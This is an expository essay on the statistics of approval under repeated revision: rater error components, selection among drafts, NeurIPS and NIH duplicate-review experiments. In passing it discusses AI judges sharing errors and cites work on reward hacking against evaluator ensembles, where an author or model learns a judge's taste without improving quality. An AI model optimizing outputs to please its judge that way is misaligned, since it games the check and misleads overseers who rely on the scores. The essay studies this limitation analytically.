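# How much a single overseer's approval tells us when outputs are revised until accepted

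## What an approval says, and how repeated attempts change it

Much written and technical work is revised or redone from scratch until a judge accepts it. A referee judges journal articles this way, and a supervisor judges thesis chapters. Increasingly, one language model writes the draft and another judges it. The *approver* is the one rater, human or AI, whose acceptance ends the revising or whose score the author is trying to raise.

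People outside the revision process usually see only the final approval, and they take it as evidence that the work is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the approver is, how many attempts came before, and what the author changed between them. Suppose a referee would accept a certain paper half the time, depending on the day. If the author can submit it up to five times, the referee has a 97% chance of accepting it even if it never improves.

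Training a language model on ratings repeats the same loop of revision and approval on a larger scale, but each round changes the model rather than a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which response people prefer, and an optimization algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

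### The four parts of a rating

Suppose a teacher gives an essay 8 out of 10. We can treat that score as the sum of four things. *Quality* is the property we want to know about. *Shared error* is a mistake or bias that all the available raters share; perhaps every teacher in the school gives a little too much credit for length. *Rater-specific taste* is a stable preference that this teacher's colleagues don't share and that isn't part of quality, say for essays that open with an anecdote. *Occasion noise* is how much the same teacher's judgement of the same essay varies from day to day.

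Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes nearly the same split as an equation. An evaluator *i* sees a candidate whose true chance of success is *q*, and forms an estimate q̂:

logit(q̂ᵢ) = logit(q) + βᵢ·x + εᵢ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *x* stands for the candidate's visible features, βᵢ for the evaluator's lasting bias towards those features, and εᵢ for noise that varies from one judgement to the next. Arbuzov then divides the bias into a part common to all evaluators, a part shared by people on the same panel, and a part specific to the individual evaluator. The individual part is taste, and the other two are shared error. Because of the panel's part, the border between taste and shared error depends on who else could be asked. If every referee comes from the same subfield, their enthusiasm for a fashionable method is shared error, but it becomes taste, and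 becomes visible, once someone from another subfield reads the paper.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models each score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times. Differences between essays on the same prompt accounted for 56.7% of the variance in scores. Another 16.7% came from some models being harsher overall than others, 14.3% from models disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% from the same model giving the same essay different scores on different runs.

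Harshness is a special kind of taste because it lowers all of a judge's scores equally. It doesn't change how one judge ranks several drafts, but it matters a good deal when a draft has to clear a fixed bar. The 56.7% includes both quality and any error that all twelve models share. Leaving harshness aside, Sunkavalli's figures imply that two of these models should correlate with each other at about 0.7, yet each correlated with the human marks at only 0.47 to 0.56. Shared error can't explain that whole gap, because some of it must come from the human marks, which were themselves imperfect (one set per essay, from online correction services).

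### Three ways to check a rating

The easiest check is to ask the same rater again. Quality, shared error and taste stay the same, so any change in the verdict is occasion noise. Human raters need time to forget their first answer. AI judges don't remember separate runs, and their noise can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of chat responses gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 repeated trials with two small OpenAI models, in which 44.7% of the variance in scores was variation among scores for the same question.

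Sunkavalli found that between 38% and 100% of this run-to-run variance, depending on the model, came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An operator can lower the temperature until the judge gives the same answer to the same input every time, but this doesn't change the judge's bias.

A good result on this check can therefore mislead, as Kishore (2026) shows in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* using simulated data. Repeated runs of one simulated AI rater agreed at about 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the figure for how well a single score would carry over to other models and other wordings of the instructions was 0.74. Kishore had also made every simulated AI rater score longer answers higher. Because all of them shared this bias, the calculation counted the effect of length as a real difference between answers, and the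 reliability figures went up. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the AI scores with those of simulated human raters who did not have it.

A *held-out rater* judges the final work but gave no feedback or score while the author was revising. Such a rater brings a different taste along with fresh noise, so the gap between the approver's score and the held-out rater's score reflects both. The usual summary is *reliability*, the correlation between two raters' scores of the same items. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define it as a ratio of variances:

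reliability = variance between works ÷ total variance of scores

Under standard assumptions, the ratio equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores. Its numerator is quality plus shared error, and its denominator is the sum of all four parts. Erosheva and colleagues estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0.34 for proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.37 for proposals reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences.

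Comparing people's agreement with themselves and with each other on the same material separates taste from noise. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant strangers' faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at only 0.37 with other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so private taste can have played only a small part. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the variance that stayed stable over time, depending on the kind of singing or speech. The share of taste therefore varies with what is being judged, and a figure from one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

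Neither check touches shared error. Two raters who make the same mistake agree with each other, and their agreement looks just like two people being right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two raters who judge false claims. If they wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that both accept the same false claim is

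p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two raters each wrongly accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 5.5%.

Correlations of that size do occur. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different developers on pairs of responses with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers could measure this only because they had the labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that judges' scores, and the disagreement among them, cannot identify a shared error without an external anchor or further assumptions. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a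 study of AI models that stand in for human users, 58% of the variance in the models' errors was shared by all of them.

Finding errors that raters share requires an *outside check*, a test of quality that does not rest on raters' impressions, such as a known correct answer or whether a program runs. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute in which each rater sees a claim and its exact opposite. Any rater who accepts both must be wrong about one. But the method misses a rater who accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent, and if two raters both do this, comparing them does not reveal the error either. Much work has no outside check. Erosheva and colleagues point out that grant and journal review have no accepted gold standard. Some researchers have used citations as one, but others object that citations miss novelty and rigour.

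### Picking the best of sixteen drafts

To see how much each part of the score matters under selection, suppose an author writes sixteen drafts, the approver scores each one, and the author keeps the draft with the highest score. Assume that quality contributes 0.2 to the variance of the scores, shared error 0.1, taste 0.3 and noise 0.4, and that these parts are independent and normally distributed. The total variance is 1, so one point is one standard deviation of the approver's scores. The numbers are invented, but they imply a reliability of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is close to the figure for NIH reviewers.

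If sixteen drafts receive independent, normally distributed scores, the highest score is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that advantage remains when the winning draft is reviewed again depends on who reviews it.

| Who scores the winning draft | Parts that carry over | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The approver, at the time of choosing | Quality, shared error, taste, noise | 1.77 |
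| The approver, a second time | Quality, shared error, taste | 1.06 |
| A held-out rater | Quality, shared error | 0.53 |
| An outside check | Quality | 0.35 |

If the parts of a score are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of each part, given the total, is the total multiplied by that part's share of the variance. A draft that scored 1.77 above the average therefore got, on average, 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71 of those points from noise, 0.53 from taste, 0.18 from shared error and 0.35 from quality. The next rater's expected score above the average is the sum of the parts that rater has in common with the approver. For a held-out rater, those parts are quality and shared error, which add up to 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53.

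The *transfer ratio* is the gain that a held-out rater sees divided by the gain that the approver sees, on comparable scales. Here it is 0.53 ÷ 1.77 = 0.30, the same number as the reliability. This is no accident of the figures. If X is the approver's score and Y the held-out rater's, both measured from their averages, then in a normal model

expected Y given X = X × Cov(X, Y) ÷ Var(X)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. When both raters' scores have the same spread, the fraction on the right is their correlation, which is the reliability. The author chose the draft by looking at X alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner. The number of drafts drops out too. With four drafts the approver sees a gain of about 1.03 and the held-out rater one of 0.31, and the ratio is again 0.30. Animal breeders have long used this relation to predict how much of the advantage of selected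 parents will show up in their offspring.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of it. Language models wrote four revisions of their own instructions at a time, and Hu and Tang scored the revisions on a small set of test questions and again on separate questions. The questions had known answers, so errors in the scores came from which questions were used, not from anyone's taste. Across nine settings, the share of the winning revision's lead that remained on the separate questions differed from the predicted share by only 0.034 on average. The difference was 0.064 when they used the normal distribution instead of the actual spread of effects. With sixteen test questions, the winning revision kept between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead over the others.

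The low end of that range arises because the formula needs the reliability among the drafts being compared, and drafts of one piece of work tend to be much alike. Published reliability figures mostly come from works of varying quality by many different people. Sixteen versions of the same paper differ less in quality, but the referee's judgments are just as noisy, so reliability is lower. Erosheva and colleagues found the same effect in the NIH scores. When they kept only the best-scoring two thirds of the proposals, the standard estimate of reliability dropped from 0.34 to zero.

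Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general result in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, because picking the highest favours estimates that are too high. When three options are equally good and the estimates have an error of one standard deviation, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With thirty options the shortfall is around two, according to the textbook passage that lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks when the options really differ, so it is close to its largest when someone chooses among near-identical drafts. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article, the shortfall drops from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard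 deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart.

Picking the top draft still makes sense. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-hopeful estimate, not a bad decision. In the example, the winning draft is better than the average one by 0.35 points, or 0.8 standard deviations of quality. A judge who saw quality perfectly would have gained 1.77 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further. For the winning draft, that means multiplying 1.77 by 0.2, which gives the gain of 0.35. But an author who has only a held-out rater knows the reliability, 0.3, and would multiply by that instead. The result, 0.53, is still too high because it includes shared error.

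The transfer ratio equals the reliability under pure selection, where the author makes drafts without guidance and keeps one. Feedback can push the ratio above or below the reliability. An author who uses the approver's comments to fix real faults adds more quality than selection would, so the held-out rater sees a larger share of the gain. If the comments mostly teach the author what this approver likes, that share falls below the reliability. Reliability is therefore a useful point of comparison for loops with feedback, provided that it is estimated from drafts of the same kind.

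### Approval after several attempts

Many approvers only accept or reject, without giving scores, but luck still affects what they accept. Hu and Tang calculate the effect for a single change that actually makes things worse by one standard error of the measurement. If people adopt the change only when it measures as an improvement, the measurements that lead to adoption overstate its value by 1.53 standard errors on average.

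An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an idea of how much errors in such verdicts reduce accuracy. A small language model produced 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and an automatic checker picked one. With a perfect checker, the chosen answer was correct 77.2% of the time. This fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. A checker that looked only at whether the answer had the right format did no better than picking at random (21.3%). Such a checker gives the same verdict on an answer every time, so asking it again would not have revealed the problem.

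Suppose half of all works are good, and the approver accepts a good work with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 works, the approver accepts 35 good ones and 15 bad ones on first review, so an approved work has a 0.7 chance of being good.

Suppose authors can now try up to five times, making only cosmetic changes between attempts, and the approver's noise is independent each time. A good work fails all five times with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, so nearly all good works are approved. A bad work fails all five times with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so about 83% of bad works are approved too. The chance that an approved work is good is then 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.832), or about 0.55, compared with 0.50 before any work was judged.

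Suppose instead that every rejection leads to a repair, which turns a bad work into a good one half the time and leaves good works alone. A work approved within five attempts now has a 0.77 chance of being good, which is higher than the chance for a work approved at first look, even though the approver is no more accurate than before.

The two cases come apart even more clearly if one knows at which attempt the approval came.

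| Approved at attempt | Chance the work is good, cosmetic changes | Chance the work is good, repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Any of the five | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A long history of rejections is thus a bad sign in one case and a good sign in the other.

The cosmetic case assumes that the noise is new on each attempt. If the approver's mistakes came entirely from stable taste, a work with only cosmetic changes would get the same verdict every time, and approval within five attempts would still mean 0.70. Authors who take a rejected paper to another journal get a new referee with different tastes, so taste then behaves like noise. Authors who stay with one approver can instead learn what that approver likes. If they learn this exactly from the comments on a first rejection, and supply it without improving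 the work, the approver accepts everything by the second look, and an approval means 0.50, no better than a coin toss.

The approver's own record hardly shows whether rejections led to repairs, to cosmetic changes that only redraw the noise in the approver's judgment, or to authors learning the approver's taste. By the fifth attempt, the approver has accepted 99% of works with repairs, 91% with cosmetic changes and 100% where the authors learned the taste. A held-out rater who is as accurate as the approver but errs independently separates the three cases better. This rater would accept 61% of the approved works if rejections led to repairs, 52% if the changes were cosmetic, and 50% if the authors had only learned the approver's taste. These gaps are small, and it would take several hundred works to tell repairs from cosmetic changes with any confidence. Real loops mix all three, and how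 much each contributes is an open question that we can't settle by arithmetic.

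## NeurIPS: the same papers judged by two committees

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, where conference papers matter to a career much as journal articles do in other fields. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, wanted to know how much acceptance depended on who reviewed a paper. They had two separate committees judge each of 170 submissions, about a tenth of the 1,678 received.

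Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, describes how the chairs divided the reviewers into two halves at random, then made some changes by hand so that both halves had experts in every area. Each committee therefore serves as a held-out rater for the other, although each "rater" is a small group. Several reviewers score a paper, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss it, and an area chair recommends a decision. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers had a duplicate, and Lawrence concedes that they may have treated those papers a little more kindly.

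Four papers dropped out. Of the other 166, both committees accepted 22 and neither accepted 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, of which one committee accepted 22 and the other accepted 21.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment when the conference was more than five times as large. They randomly divided the reviewers and area chairs for each duplicated paper and told none of them that a second copy existed. When authors received the first reviews, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration.

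| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one only | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptance rate of a given committee | 26% | 23% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee accepted | 51% | 49% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee rejected | 18% | 15% |
| Accepted by at least one committee | 39% | 34% |

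In 2014, a paper had a 26% chance of being accepted by a committee if nothing else was known about it, and a 51% chance if the other committee had accepted it. An acceptance was therefore informative, but about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run its review again. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 166 papers. Lawrence's slides, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again at between 38% and 64%, compared with 25% if committees picked at random.

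The 2021 figures give a narrower range with the same centre. The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Choosing at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, notes that the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. These count as agreements because the authors withdrew both copies. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Huang also warns that accounts of both years quote the figure 50.6%, but for 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed, and for 2021 it is the share that the other committee overturned.

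### A second chance at acceptance

The same tables show that a second committee raised a paper's chance of acceptance by about half in both years, without anyone improving the submission. In 2014, a given committee accepted 26% of the papers, and at least one of the two accepted 39%. In 2021, these figures were 23% and 34%. If the decisions had been pure luck, at least one committee would have accepted about 45% of the papers in 2014 and 40% in 2021, so the actual gain was about two thirds of what luck alone would have given.

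A smaller conference had a similar figure. In *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, Bast (2018) had two committees judge all 51 submissions to one track of an algorithms conference. Each accepted 11 papers (22%), and together they accepted 15 (29%).

The experiments had no third committee, but a simple model gives a rough idea of how much an acceptance on the second try tells us. Suppose that each paper has a fixed merit on which all committees would agree if they made no errors, and that each committee adds its own independent, normally distributed error. If the errors are just large enough to reproduce the 2014 table, a third committee would accept about 63% of the papers that both committees accepted, about 37% of those that only one accepted, and about 46% of all papers with at least one acceptance. An outsider who knows that a paper was accepted, but not whether it had one attempt or two,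 should therefore put the chance that another committee would accept it between 46% and 51%. If the outsider also knows that a first committee rejected the paper, the chance falls to 37%, which is still well above the 26% for an unknown paper.

Both committees judged the same unrevised manuscript, so neither's comments could improve the version the other read. In 2021, authors answered each set of reviews separately, and some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. This could have made the committees look less consistent than they were. The effect must have been small in the clearest cases, 50 papers whose authors commented on only one copy, because only two of the 50 were accepted by either committee.

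Authors also seek second judgments on their own initiative. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, found far more near-identical submissions than they had expected. AAAI's next rules explicitly forbid disguised duplicates, and NeurIPS now forbids submitting very similar papers in the hope that one is accepted. Authors may still send a rejected paper elsewhere. Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that did not make it into the 2014 conference and found 427 in other venues, many of them well regarded, and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Nobody knows how many of those papers had improved in the meantime and how many had only met different reviewers.

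### How much of a score do reviewers share?

To find out why the committees differed, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to all the review scores from 2014, which ran from 1 to 10. The score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the part of the score that depends on the paper alone, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and ε is everything else about how this reviewer saw this paper. The model treats each as normally distributed, with estimated variances of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for ε. After the chairs corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation was common to the reviewers and half was specific to the individual reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, call the reviewer-specific half subjective.

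They call the first half, *f*, objective quality, but in the terms used earlier it is quality plus shared error, and ε is taste plus occasion noise.

The even split probably overstates how informative one reviewer's score is. If half of each score were common to all reviewers and the rest independent, the average of three reviewers' scores on one committee should correlate at 0.75 with the average of three on the other. In 2014 the correlation was 0.55. A likely reason is that the scores date from after the discussions, when reviewers of the same copy had read each other's opinions and adjusted their own. The model counts any agreement they reached as a property of the paper.

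Later data fit this explanation. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) compared scores before and after discussion at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. For 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues compared separate committees at NeurIPS, the correlation barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Discussion made members of a committee agree more with each other, but hardly any more with the other committee. Bast, however, reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM) that her two committees' rankings became noticeably more alike after reviewers had discussed each paper, though further debate over the borderline papers added nothing. Her conference was small and close-knit, and she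 followed up on every unanswered message.

The correlation between committees can be used to estimate the reliability of a single reviewer, which must be lower because averaging several people's scores cancels some of what is peculiar to each. Huang calculates a reliability of 0.26 for one NeurIPS reviewer in 2021 if committees had four reviewers, which seems to have been usual, and 0.32 if they had three. Both are a little below the 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues estimated for NIH reviewers. If single reviewers with this reliability each accepted 23% of papers, a paper accepted by one would have a 34% to 37% chance of being accepted by the next, assuming normally distributed scores. For the actual committees, the figure was 49%. The NeurIPS results therefore overstate how reliable one approver deciding alone would be.

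Conferences have kept growing since, and reviewers' first impressions may have become less informative. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying first-round judgements at ICLR fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in the round for 2027, which had 40,458 papers with public ratings. In their simulation of that round, fresh reviewers would accept 47% of the accepted papers again, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random. The simulation uses only scores from before discussion. Final scores up to 2025 show no such decline, and Huang, who also used final scores, found no clear trend.

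### Poor papers are easier to recognise than good ones

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with the number of citations each paper had by 2021. Across all papers, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. But presentation at the conference may itself bring citations, so they also looked at accepted and rejected papers separately. Scores had no relation to later citations among the accepted papers, while rejected papers with higher scores were cited somewhat more. Lawrence repeated the comparison with citations from 2024 and saw the same pattern. He and Cortes concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

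The citations alone don't quite establish that. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range weakens a correlation, as it did for the best-scoring NIH proposals. The rejected group covers a wider range, and it leaves out nearly half of the rejected papers, which Lawrence couldn't trace. Citations are also a disputed measure of quality.

Bast's experiment supports the conclusion without them. Her two committees labelled 20 and 17 papers as clear rejects, and neither committee considered accepting any paper the other had labelled this way. Of the nine papers that one committee regarded as clear accepts, the other rejected four.

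If committees agree mainly on which papers are weakest, accepting fewer papers should make a conference's choices more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues could test this because area chairs had marked which decisions were marginal, and the conference gives a few accepted papers a talk or a short "spotlight" presentation while the rest get a poster.

| Papers counted as accepted in 2021 | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Improvement on random choice |
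|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except marginal posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Marginal rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and spotlights, and had only three in common. Since their average scores correlated at 0.586, one would expect about seven. The shortfall could be due to chance, but area chairs also considered how widely a paper would appeal, which depends on taste more than most criteria do. Accepting more papers would not have made the conference's choices much less arbitrary, relative to chance.

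As long as scores carry some information, a higher bar raises the average quality of accepted papers, even if the list becomes more arbitrary. But we can be less certain that a given paper on the list deserved its place more than one that just missed.

### When committees value different things

Some of this disagreement may be proper. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, objects to treating low agreement among reviewers as a mark against peer review, because experts can legitimately differ over how to interpret and apply their field's criteria. For example, one reviewer may value a new idea more than a careful experiment, while another may do the opposite. Choosing reviewers who all think alike would increase agreement but probably lead to worse decisions.

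The 2021 chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers on 99. Respondents said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some splits came from different views of a contribution's value. In others, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed.

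Lee's objection is therefore valid for the word "subjective". If only one reviewer notices that a proof fails, that reviewer is correct, but the calibration model still puts the resulting low score into ε along with whims and bad moods. Half of the variation is specific to individual reviewers, but that half is not necessarily all error.

But this objection matters little to someone who sees only the acceptance. The chairs had assigned reviewers largely at random, so neither committee had known priorities that a reader could take into account. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 51% chance of accepting it, whether their disagreements came from carelessness or from defensible priorities. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when the 2021 chairs asked them to rank their joint papers, which suggests that there may be no single correct ranking for reviewers to find.

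Even perfect agreement between committees would not show that their decisions were right. *APRES* (2026) repeated the comparison with language models as reviewers and found that they can be much more consistent than the human committees, but models that share a bias will also agree. Lawrence concludes his slides on the NeurIPS experiment by saying that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. A good paper that one committee wrongly rejects may be accepted by the next, unless every committee makes the same error.

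## Grant applications judged by separate reviewers and panels

Research funders also rely on the scores of a few experts, and rejected applicants often revise and resubmit. At NIH, three reviewers usually score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A larger panel then discusses the better half, and every member scores those applications. According to The New York Times' *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas* (2018), NIH usually funded the best 10% to 15%.

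NIH panel meetings are confidential, so a team led by Elizabeth Pier at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recreated them. In their 2018 study, 43 experienced reviewers judged 25 cancer research applications. NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision.

Reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Erosheva and colleagues report that the team estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0 from 83 ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The reviewers' written lists of strengths and weaknesses didn't agree either. Two reviewers could list the same number of strengths and weaknesses and still give quite different scores, although all had received the same instructions.

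Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, isolated the scoring step by giving reviewers mock critiques to score. The risks described in a critique affected scores more than the strengths did, and each reviewer's general leniency also affected them. Leniency can matter a good deal for applications near the funding line. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions.

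*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders for signs of which reviewers are likely to stray from their colleagues. Reviewers' age and gender changed the average disagreement by only 1% or 2%. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Consistent differences in how far reviewers strayed accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Someone who sees one reviewer's approval therefore can't correct it much by learning who the reviewer was.

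### Strong applications are hard to tell apart

Erosheva and colleagues object to citing the 2018 result as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary, as some writers have, because the 25 applications came from roughly the top 18% of those submitted to NIH. When applications are nearly equal in merit, as drafts of one paper are, reliability must be low however good the reviewers are. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

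Suppose five applications have true merits of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the NIH scale. The variance of these numbers is 2. Suppose also that a reviewer's scores are typically off by two points, which gives the errors a variance of 4. Then

reliability = 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.33

which is close to the 0.34 for all NIH applications. Now take away the three weakest applications and keep only the 3 and the 4. The variance in merit falls to 0.25, and the reviewer's errors stay the same:

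reliability = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4) = 0.06

The reviewer is as accurate as before. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this reviewer would score the better application higher 92% of the time when comparing the 3 with the 7, and 64% of the time when comparing the 3 with the 4.

A reliability estimate of exactly zero can also arise by chance. The usual method takes the variation among the applications' average scores, subtracts the variation that reviewers' errors alone would produce, and records zero if the result is negative. With two or three reviewers per application, a negative result occurs often when the true reliability is low and sometimes when it is higher.

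However, Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration overstates how much of the 2018 result range restriction can explain. They selected the best NIH applications using the same scores whose reliability they then calculated. An application with one poor score stays in such a selection only if another reviewer gave it a very good score, and this alone lowers the correlation between reviewers. The applications in the 2018 study had come through earlier NIH panels, so the new reviewers' scores played no part in choosing them.

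We can estimate how much range restriction lowers reliability by assuming that merit and errors are normally distributed and that one reviewer's reliability is 0.34 over the full range. If a separate group of three reviewers picks the top 18%, a new reviewer's reliability among those applications falls to about 0.21. If the first group picked the true top 18% without error, it would fall to about 0.10. The upper limit of the 2018 study's confidence interval is 0.14, so range restriction accounts for much of the drop from 0.34, but perhaps not all of it. Another possible reason is that the researchers had replaced the applicants' names. Real NIH reviewers know whose work they are judging and may agree partly because they recognise a well-known laboratory.

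A larger experiment suggests that the true reliability of reviewers' scores for applications of this kind is low but above zero. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, analyzed 412 scientists' ratings of 48 applications. Each application had about 26 reviewers instead of three or four. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. By far the largest part of the variation was specific to one reviewer's reading of one application. Since nobody scored the same application twice, we can't tell how much of that part was taste and how much was occasion noise.

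NIH had rejected half of the 48 applications, then funded revised versions of them. Its panels had given the funded half an average score of 1.9 and the rejected half 3.9. The new reviewers' scores can't have shown a gap nearly that large. Their reliability was 0.08, so even if all the consistent differences between applications were differences between the two halves, one reviewer's score for a funded application would have been better than another reviewer's score for a rejected one only about two times in three. In the 2018 study, too, reviewers' scores didn't distinguish the applications that NIH had funded on the first attempt from those it had funded on the second.

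The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Reviewers can tell weak applications from strong ones, but they are poor at ranking the strong ones. This narrower claim still covers the decisions that matter most to applicants, because a funding line at 10% to 15% falls among the strong applications. UW–Madison limited the claim in this way when it announced the study, saying that reviewers' scores couldn't distinguish between the proposals left after the weaker ones were removed.

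*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the high bar for funding, because two reviewers who rarely call anything fundable will agree on most rejections even if they choose at random. Reviewers' scores differed by more points on the poorer applications, but a difference between "fair" and "deficient" doesn't change who gets the money.

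Scores can also be close together when reviewers have little ability to rank the applications. Among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores differed least at the Foundation Dam, by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and most at the Kavli Trust, by 1.00. Yet Hesselberg and colleagues estimated a single reviewer's reliability at only 0.18 for Dam and 0.26 for Kavli. Dam's reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so their scores could be close even when they disagreed about the order. The same caution applies to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, which reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European research programme and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain it.

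Pier and her co-authors recommended that funders remove the weaker proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. A lottery would lose almost no information if reliability among the remaining proposals were zero. At a reliability of 0.08 or 0.2 it would lose some, and whether that matters depends on how much reviewing time the funder saves and how much fairer the process becomes.

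### Sixty Australian applications judged twice

An experiment at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council compared actual funding decisions. Two panels, each with four reviewers, independently judged 60 applications for early-career funding, without knowing which ones had a duplicate. Both panels funded 14 applications, neither funded 36, and they disagreed on the other 10.

The two panels agreed on 83% of the applications (confidence interval 73% to 92%). Together they made 38 decisions to fund, and in 28 of these (74%) the other panel also funded the application. The corresponding figure for NeurIPS papers was about half. When one panel rejected an application, the other funded it 12% of the time.

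Some agreement would happen by chance. The researchers adjusted for this and got 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random choice would produce. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of this kind, is about 0.62 on the same counts. The 2021 NeurIPS committees had a kappa of 0.35, so the Australian panels showed clearly more agreement by either figure, though 60 applications leave a wide margin of error.

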